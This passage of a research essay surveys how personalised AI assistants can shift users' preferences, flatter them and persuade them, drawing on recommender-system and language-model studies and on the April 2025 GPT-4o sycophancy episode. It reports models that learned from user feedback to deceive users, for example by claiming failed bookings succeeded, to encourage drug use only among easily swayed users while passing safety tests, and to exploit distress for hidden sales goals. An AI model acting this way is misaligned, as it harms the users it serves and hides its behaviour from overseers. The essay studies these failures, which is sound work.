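Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, argue that being subject to another's unchecked power is already a loss of freedom, even if that power is never used. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could do so at any time and for any reason. Similarly, a platform owner that has never altered an assistant's answers for a sponsor may still be able to start doing so for every user at once, without asking them.

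Republican theorists object to power that lacks checks. People routinely depend on banks, which could misuse what they know about customers, and on surgeons, who could do far worse. But auditors and courts limit what banks do, professional bodies can strike off surgeons, and customers can go elsewhere. How far the objection applies to an assistant therefore depends on who can inspect it, whether the law constrains its owner, and how hard it is to leave.

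Some political philosophers argue by a different route for a related conclusion, that the main wrong in targeted advertising and recommendations is the power a few companies hold over whole populations. They doubt that these practices gravely wrong most individuals, because a targeted advertisement rarely changes any one person's mind, most of the choices involved are small, and people become harder to sway as more is at stake. But small effects add up. Suppose an influence changes one loan decision in a hundred, and each change costs the borrower $1,500. The expected loss is $15 per person, which few would bother to complain about, but among a million borrowers, 10,000 people would lose $15 million in total. In a close election, a shift of one voter in a hundred could decide the result.

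The republican argument supports that conclusion, but it also gives the individual a complaint that the $15 leaves out. A borrower whose loan was never affected has no money to claim back. They are still taking advice from someone who could have changed that advice at will, and they cannot find out whether that happened.

The reassuring part of the assessment also fits assistants less well than advertisements. People see most advertisements next to something else and know to discount them. They ask an assistant which loan to take or whether to leave a marriage, so the stakes are often high and the influence comes in advice they requested. That is a reason to expect larger effects on individuals, though only experiments can show whether they occur. The same philosophers warn against giving governments free access to the platforms' data and controls as a remedy, because this would pass the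 power to institutions that already have a great deal of it.

### When personalisation enlarges autonomy

Much of what an assistant knows about a person can strengthen all three parts of autonomy. A borrower who has always given up on reading loan agreements can have one explained in short sentences, using their own figures, and ask as many questions as they like without feeling foolish. An assistant with a memory can point out that a new loan conflicts with the plan to buy a flat that the borrower mentioned in March. It can also find a credit union they had never heard of. For someone who would otherwise rely on a salesman on commission, this is a large gain in independence.

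An assistant can also use its knowledge of when a person's judgement is weakest to help them. The borrower might tell the assistant never to discuss loans after ten at night and to bring up any late request again at breakfast. The assistant then uses the same record of tired decisions as in the late-night offer, but to carry out a choice the borrower made with a clear head. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that people can meaningfully consent to influence, using the example of a person who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

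Help that the person did not ask for is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend arguably supports her autonomy overall, but an honest way of helping would still have been better. An assistant that quietly hides loan offers from a borrower it classifies as reckless is in the friend's position, except that it may have misread the borrower's profile.

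The case for personalisation assumes that the assistant is working towards the user's goals. In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) describes a condition in which people trust an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the resulting harms, and treats trust itself as a source of unequal power. An assistant's warmth and memory make it useful to confide in, but they also make people less likely to check its advice.

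Erickson's paper provides a framework for thinking about these harms but doesn't measure how often they happen. It explains why the sponsored list is worse coming from an assistant than from a price-comparison site, where people half expect commissions. It also covers the flattery, whatever the model intended, because the assistant seems to be on the borrower's side while following a goal, high ratings, that has diverged from the borrower's interests. The late-night offer fits the framework less well, because the assistant has admitted what it is doing.

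A gap between the owner's goals and the user's is not always a betrayal. A company can make money from good advice, as an honest mechanic does, and for most requests the two sets of goals probably coincide. The test is what the owner does when they conflict. The instruction about loans after ten at night protects the borrower only if the owner will not override it when a lender offers to pay for the eleven o'clock slot.

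## How learning from users' reactions can teach a system to change its users

An assistant can come to work against its user without anyone at the company intending it, as with the praise for the food truck. Users' reactions depend on their tastes, moods and beliefs, and the system's output can change all three. Yet training on those reactions usually treats what users want as fixed, so that the system only has to discover it.

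A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system meant to serve those wants. Many such shifts are welcome, as when a music app gets someone interested in jazz. The worry is training that rewards a shift because it is profitable, whether or not the user would have agreed to it.

### A choice over ten rounds

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Suppose the user's tastes in round t are θ_t and the system shows item a_t. The reward is then R(θ_t, a_t), and the system is trained to maximise the sum of these rewards over all rounds. The item shown in one round also affects the user's tastes in the next. The system can therefore raise the sum by serving existing tastes better or by moving the user towards tastes that yield higher rewards.

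In an invented example, a news app's reward is the chance of a click. Option A is local news, which earns 0.6 in every round, or 6.0 over ten rounds. Option B is angry political commentary, which earns only 0.3 the first time. The user then acquires a taste for it, so it earns 0.9 in each of the next nine rounds, for a total of 8.4. A learner that looks only one round ahead picks A, while one that maximises the total over all ten rounds picks B.

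Over n rounds, A earns 0.6n and B earns 0.9n − 0.6, so they are level after two rounds and B leads from the third. Many systems give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, but over ten rounds B still has the higher weighted total even if each round counts for only slightly more than half as much as the one before.

The total of 8.4 does not show that the user changed. Ten rounds of B are worth 3.0, half as much as A, if every round is judged by the taste the user started with, and 9.0 if every round is judged by the taste they ended up with.

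Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalise this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They say a system has an incentive to influence someone if every one of its best strategies changes how that person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. For a person with two possible tastes and a one-way shift between them, they prove that this incentive always appears over a long enough run if the average reward after the shift can exceed the best average without it. The news app meets this condition, with an average reward of 0.9 after the shift and at most 0.6 without it.

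A real learner finds the profitable shift only if it shows the unpopular option often enough to notice that clicks improve later.

### Simulated recommenders that found the second option

Researchers first looked for this behaviour in recommender systems, which learned from clicks long before assistants learned from ratings. One obvious safeguard is to make the learner count only its immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how this can fail. Their learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on both its current and previous moves. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earned a full point more in the next. With the safeguard in place, the learner defected, as intended.

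They then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and duplicates of the best-scoring 20 per cent regularly replace the worst 20 per cent. In large populations the learners often cooperated, giving up reward now for reward later, although the reward for each move had not changed. Selection among the copies had reintroduced the incentive to seek future reward, which the designers had removed.

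In a simulated news service, the same change made predictions accurate sooner and shifted readers' interests further. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, so the weaker ones apparently couldn't exploit it. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple games but not in the news service. Their result matters for assistants because a company that tests several versions and keeps the one whose users return most is also selecting among copies of a learner, even if it trained each version to look only one reply ahead.

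In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender that learned a complete strategy for making 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10 per cent chance of clicking each of the other kinds. Based on field research on polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own.

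With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it showed them centrist articles. A simple alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked source did about as well. Training converged on the manipulative strategy anyway, so a company could end up with a manipulative recommender without gaining much from it.

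If such shifts can be predicted, a designer can penalise them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on users' past choices to forecast how their tastes would change under a new recommender. They then gave the recommender extra reward for items that users would also have liked with their original tastes, or with tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

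Without the penalty, a far-sighted recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But judged by the users' original tastes, its choices scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-sighted one's. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender scored 5.28 for engagement and 6.21 by the original tastes. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, enough to matter to a company that depends on engagement.

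In all three studies, the researchers designed the simulated users so that a system could get better results by changing them. Carroll and colleagues, for example, made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a system could benefit from shifting others toward those tastes. The studies are good evidence that ordinary training can teach a system to use such an opportunity when it exists, but they don't show how often it exists with real people.

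### Which of a person's preferences should count

The penalty needs a standard for which changes count as harmless, and random recommendations are a rough stand-in for life without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible standards. The table shows how each applies to the news app.

| Judge each round by | Choice in the ten-round case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at that moment | B | Rewards moving people to tastes that pay better |
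| The taste they end up with | B | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The taste they started with | A | Can lock in wants that the person would have outgrown |
| The taste they would have had without the system | A, if that taste would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping people to improve on their natural course |
| Their current taste, with all influence forbidden | A, on the same condition | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
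| Their current taste, looking one round ahead | A | Makes the system less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| One taste singled out as correct | Depends on the taste | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every taste they could come to have, acting only if all of them prefer the result to no system | Depends on what the user would read without the app | Often permits nothing |

Several rules that choose A here fail in other cases. Judging by the user's starting taste fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, miserable. Looking only one round ahead fails with clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to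 avoid clickbait, so a longer view sometimes protects users.

We can't tell which rule is right from the numbers alone. If option B were piano lessons, dull in the first week and enjoyable afterwards, the numbers would be the same, but many people would be glad of the push. The user's later approval isn't enough to decide the question either, since the shift may have produced that approval. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each person wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's own preferences. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

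### Language models trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when researchers trained an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users, used other language models to supply the ratings, and retrained it on the results, repeating the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

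The four settings had about 128,000 different openings between them. Users confided a temptation such as drug use, asked for a booking through a broken tool, wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions. Within a few cycles, the model was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

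Every simulated user in these first runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues used a mixed population to repeat the runs in which users confided in the model. As few as 2 per cent of these users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and sound advice to everyone else. It told them apart by background text about each user, even when that text no longer described the 2 per cent as gullible. A stored user profile could supply similar cues.

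Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. In the 2 per cent case, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted). Adding safety examples that made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

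These experiments had no real users, and the model mostly learned to win approval in one or two turns, not to change tastes slowly as in the ten-round case. The closest match to that case was the setting about trying something harmful, where the model left out the drawbacks because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated its later replies higher. Williams and colleagues call that arrangement unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. That explanation is fair, but the long-term effect has still not been demonstrated in language models.

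Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a version of its assistant on the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. Meta's researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They gave the new score a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, then tested both on real users against a version without it.

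Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight and 28 per cent with the larger. The assistant's tone became more "positive and bubbly". Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Models trained too heavily on the reaction began ending their replies with "Bye! Sending Love!". Meta had picked this reaction partly because people who used it more on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. Han and colleagues list users returning the next day as another signal a company could train on. They measured what people clicked but didn't test whether anyone's wants changed.

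In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained Qwen and Llama models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models did somewhat better with their audiences, and misaligned behaviour such as disinformation rose on average, though not on every test. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 15 models used a customer's distress or money troubles to push a hidden sales goal. However, those models got the goal from their instructions rather than learning it from customers' reactions.

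*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user who weighs evidence perfectly can still become confident of something false if the chatbot chooses what to tell them in order to agree with them. Users who suspect this are misled much less often, but it can still happen.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally provided the best-documented real case. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

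OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update it examines added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, training amplifies any preference for agreement in the ratings.

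OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it relied on the users' approval. The user trial was a form of selection like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, and it favoured the flattering version. Researchers studying real conversations have also found that users gave higher ratings to some replies with disempowerment potential.

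The case shows that user approval helped push a widely used assistant in a direction its owner didn't want. It is weaker evidence that an assistant can change users' preferences, because the update lasted only a few days and OpenAI published nothing on whether users wanted more flattery afterwards. The company's account also doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

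In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, as it does with clickbait, but not with flattery that they come to need. In the ten-round case, taking the long view made option B attractive.

### What experiments on social media found

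Large experiments should be able to detect whether ranking systems change what people want, and several have found very little effect. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, these users had spent much less time on the platforms and had seen more political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation had barely changed. In a companion study of about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content they saw from like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on their attitudes.

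A common reply is that three months is short and that the researchers changed only one part of the system. The participants had already used the ranked feed for years, and they kept the same friends and followed the same accounts during the study. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested part of this on X by assigning almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the ranking on made people's views on several political issues more conservative but did not change their party loyalties. When people who already had the ranked feed were switched off it, their views did not shift back. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after the switch.

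So removing a ranking system does not reverse what it has done, and the null results from Facebook and Instagram are weaker evidence about years of exposure than they seem. But the X experiment was shorter and still found an effect, so length can't fully explain the null results. Differences between the platforms or their content probably matter too. The X result also doesn't show that the software had learned to shift opinions because it was rewarded for doing so. The shift may have been a by-product of showing people whatever they were likely to click.

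Averages also tend to hide the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If a system moved 2 per cent of its users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.4 points, which even a very large experiment could miss. Political attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure, since they are fairly settled by the middle of an election campaign. Training on engagement rewards a system for any taste that brings people back, such as a liking for outrage or praise.

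A direct test would give one group of users an assistant trained on their reactions and another group the same assistant without that training, for a year or more. Researchers would first ask both groups what they wanted from the assistant, and would look separately at the people who seemed easiest to influence. Only the owner of a closed platform can run this experiment there or allow someone else to.

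## How memory and user profiles make an assistant more agreeable

Training on approval can make a model agreeable to everyone. Memory adds information about what a particular user would like to hear, and researchers have begun to measure how much models act on it. They use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and personalisation affects some more than others.

If the borrower with the food-truck plan says that food trucks hardly ever fail, an assistant that goes along with this is agreeing with a false claim. The user may also leave the claim unspoken, as when someone describes a quarrel and asks "Was I wrong?", hoping to hear no.

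An assistant can also adopt a user's outlook. If its notes show that the borrower distrusts banks, it might describe every loan as a trap without stating anything false. Emotional validation, such as saying that the year has been hard and that wanting a fresh start is natural, may be true but doesn't help the borrower judge whether the truck will make money.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, covers another failure, which only such assistants can have. Its questions are about plausible events that the user never mentioned, and the assistant fails if it claims to remember them.

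### Why a profile invites agreement

A model might be trained on two kinds of conversation, with scores invented here for illustration. In the first, users mention a business plan neutrally, and a reply that praises the plan scores half a point lower than a frank one. Under the usual formula for converting scores into preferences, a person would then prefer the praise about 38 per cent of the time. In the second, users are obviously proud of their plan, and praise scores half a point higher than a frank reply, so a person would prefer it about 62 per cent of the time. A model trained on both learns to praise the plans of proud people. If a user later asks a neutral question but their profile says "excited about the food truck", the request looks like one from a proud owner, so the model is more likely to praise the plan.

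Real ratings favour agreement less than this example assumes. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three public collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

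Companies also use language models as raters, which can add their own bias. When the Meta researchers had Claude Opus write a marking scheme for "social harmony", the scheme rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on schemes for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Training on schemes that stressed a value produced about 3 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than training on schemes that stressed its opposite.

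How software condenses chats into memory also seems to affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found that the models were more sycophantic with these systems than when they read the earlier chats themselves. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. A likely reason is that a short note keeps a person's opinion but drops the doubts they expressed about it.

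### Tests with real users' memories

Most tests of sycophancy use invented users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had 38 American students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. A model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile of at most 20 sentences about their personality.

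The main test used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. In one, the writer had asked a friend who cooks to wear a hairnet. Five models answered each question with no background, with a student's chats, with a student's memory profile, and with unrelated text about as long as the chats. Another model marked a reply as sycophantic only if the reply did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. This model's judgements matched the majority of three human markers about 81 per cent of the time.

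| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 (not significant) | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | +5 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | −6 (not significant) |

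The changes are in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, cleared the user of blame in 30 per cent of its replies without a memory profile and in roughly 75 per cent with one, a rise of about 45 points.

These effects are very large, but the profile may not be their only cause. It came with an instruction to answer based on the user's personality traits, and the raw chats did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Companies also give their commercial assistants instructions about using memory, and may word them more carefully. The researchers could not test those systems directly.

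Two other results are evidence against the idea that models agree more because they know the user better. Students rated how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had guessed their personality, and higher ratings were not associated with more agreement. The unrelated text, which contained nothing about any student, raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. Some of the apparent effect of personalisation may therefore come from having more text in the context window.

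Knowing the user affected how closely the models' answers matched the user's political views. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the student's chats, and the students rated how closely each reply matched their own views. Adding the chats made no difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could not infer them at all. On election integrity, for example, one reply proposed photo identification for voters and another proposed paper ballots. Both can be accurate answers, so a user who always received the one closer to their own views would find no error to object to.

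### A smaller effect across 14 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalisation, using 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They labelled each claim in advance as, for example, false, disputed or impossible to verify, so that agreeing with a correct claim did not count as a failure. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models in this test were responding to what the profile said.

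The effect weakened when other text came between the profile and the message. Agreement was 2.42 points above the level with no personalisation when that text was about 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding, and 3.53 points above it when the text was a conversation by the same invented person. Personal conversation without any profile also raised agreement by about 2 points, even when it came from a different person.

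The figures of 45 and 6.97 are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things. The 45 is the largest result among five models, while the 6.97 is an average over 14, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies. Jain and colleagues asked only about quarrels in which the user was at fault, and counted any reply that failed to say so. The Meta messages also covered facts, users' opinions of their own work and the nature of AI, and the marking depended on whether each claim deserved a challenge. One study used profiles drawn from real chats, while the other used profiles of invented people. Neither figure measures how often an assistant in daily use gives in to its user.

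Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that the median of 18 models failed 97 per cent of their tests for sycophancy caused by memory. But they built the tests by searching for combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail. The result therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but not how often it appears in conversations. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

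### Advisers and debating partners

Personalisation can even make a model more willing to challenge its user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models questions with and without a short description of an invented user. Another model then compared each pair of replies, so a score of 50 per cent means the description made no difference.

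When users asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66 per cent of comparisons and more hesitant in 70 per cent, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27 per cent. The models apparently used information about the user to suggest a different view of the problem. In debates, however, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70 per cent of comparisons.

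Kelley and Riedl used stories from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues. They found that personalised replies were more sympathetic, but that the models did not change whom they blamed. They did not tell the models how to use the description, which strengthens the suspicion that the instruction produced much of the rise with Gemini and Claude. Their descriptions were also random combinations of traits such as age, income and personality, so they contained less information than a real memory would.

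One model then defended a position through ten rounds of objections. It did not give way more often when it knew who the opponent was, but it did when the objections drew on the opponent's personal experience. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 266 real people. The study instructed GPT-4o to argue against each participant's view on a topic such as compulsory community service in schools. One participant explained that they had started volunteering only because their school required it and had come to love it. The model praised the story and moved towards their side, although one person's good experience is weak evidence about a rule for every school. Personal stories shifted the model about as often as logical arguments did, roughly 40 per cent of the time.

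The model's position moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale when it had no information about the participant, and by 1.48 points when it did. Participants' own opinions moved by about 0.9 points in both groups, not significantly more than the 0.75 points among people who had only read a written argument. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated by how much. Someone who uses an assistant to test an opinion may therefore believe it has withstood strong opposition when the assistant mostly gave way.

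### What agreeable replies do to people

The best evidence on how flattery affects people comes from experiments that did not use memory. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In one of the study's cases, described in The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

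In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with an assistant over eight rounds. The researchers set half the assistants to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half to be less accommodating. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The flattering assistant mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the result.

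Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in March 2026, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people in all. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The main experiment compared a flattering assistant with a franker one and had no group that talked to neither, so part of the difference may come from the frank assistant persuading people that they had been wrong.

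An experiment on opinions makes that reading more plausible. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in Britain spent a few minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with an assistant that argued for or against it. They rated the assistant as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved more when it disagreed with them. Matching the user's personality did not improve ratings in the same way, and introverts thought less of an introverted assistant.

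Some of the apparent persuasion by the assistant that disagreed may be an artefact, because people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a milder one when asked again. Still, both experiments suggest that the main harm of an agreeable assistant is that it doesn't correct people's mistakes. People are unlikely to notice this, because they also think the agreeable assistant is better.

### Adapting the tone and adapting the facts

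A defender of personalisation can fairly argue that good advisers adapt to the person they are advising. A doctor may explain the same diagnosis very differently to a frightened patient and a medical colleague without flattering either. Kelley and Riedl's results on personal advice support this defence, since the replies became warmer and also challenged the user more.

The content of advice should often change as well. The borrower's divorce is a good reason to mention joint accounts, and an allergy is a good reason to change a recipe. A detail in the profile should change the content if it affects which answer is right, but not if it only affects how welcome the answer will be. The borrower's excitement about the food truck is a reason to break bad news gently, but it doesn't change how many food trucks fail. If the borrower would happily earn less to be their own boss, that changes whether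 the risk is worth taking, but not the risk itself. An assistant that leaves out the failure rate to spare their feelings has adapted the facts, even if everything it says is true.

One check is to ask the same question with a profile of someone who dreads the idea of running a business. The wording may differ, but both replies should include the failure rate and the warning about debt.

In practice, it is hard to change a model's tone without changing anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. They asked each question both plainly and with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, to separate errors caused by the user's belief from ordinary mistakes. Training for warmth could increase both kinds of error. The hesitancy that Kelley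 and Riedl measured is probably a case where tone affects which facts the user takes in, because a borrower who reads that it "might be worth thinking about" the failure rate may not realise that this was the warning.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant correctly judges when to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. Being good at using memories does not seem to make a model much better at ignoring them when it should. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories, while GPT-5.2 was best at resisting misleading ones.

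## Whether tailoring to the individual makes an assistant more persuasive

Knowing what a person wants to hear makes it easier for an assistant to please them, but not necessarily to change their mind. To do that, it would have to choose the argument most likely to work on them, prepare for their usual objection or use examples from their job. In the largest experiment on the question, this kind of tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Results from smaller experiments range from a clear gain to a clear loss.

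### How researchers isolate the effect

A model that has a listener's profile may persuade them for other reasons, such as good arguments or the listener never having thought about the topic. To find out what the profile adds, researchers need three groups. In the first, a model argues for a position without data about the person. In the second, the same model argues for the same position with that data. The third is a control group that has no persuasive conversation.

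Suppose average agreement with a statement is 50 points in the control group, 58 after the plain argument and 59 after the tailored one. The tailored argument raised agreement by 9 points, but the tailoring accounts for only 1 of them. Without the plain version for comparison, researchers would find only the 9-point difference and might attribute all of it to personalisation.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three political persuasion experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which participants received tailored replies. A later analysis of the results identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group that received untailored replies, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

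Another useful comparison is to show people messages tailored to somebody else. If these persuade as well as correctly tailored messages, the personal data can't explain any advantage over untailored ones, and the instruction to tailor has probably changed the writing in some other way.

### The largest experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

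The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest added the person's first rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second fine-tuned the model on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and political party. In the third, a reward model trained on all these data predicted how well each of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person, and the software sent the one it ranked highest.

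On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any study. A typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation contributed less than a twentieth of that. The table compares this with the other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Compared with | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
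|---|---|---|
| Data about the person | The same set-up without the data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | The trend across models of different sizes | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | An instruction only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight Llama models) | The same models without it | 2.32 |
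| GPT-4o with OpenAI's post-training of March 2025 | GPT-4o with its post-training of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The last row shows the effect of OpenAI's ordinary post-training, which only the platform owner controls. OpenAI did not design this training to do well in the experiment, yet it changed the model's persuasiveness about eight times as much as personal data did.

Most of these gains seem to come from the number of facts a model supplies. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When instructed to supply facts, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Moral reframing, a kind of tailoring that puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

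Persuading with facts made the models less accurate, probably because a model that has to supply more facts includes more doubtful ones. About 81 per cent of all the models' claims were accurate, but for the later version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it had to concentrate on facts. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the earlier version's. The false claims do not seem to be persuading people. One model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

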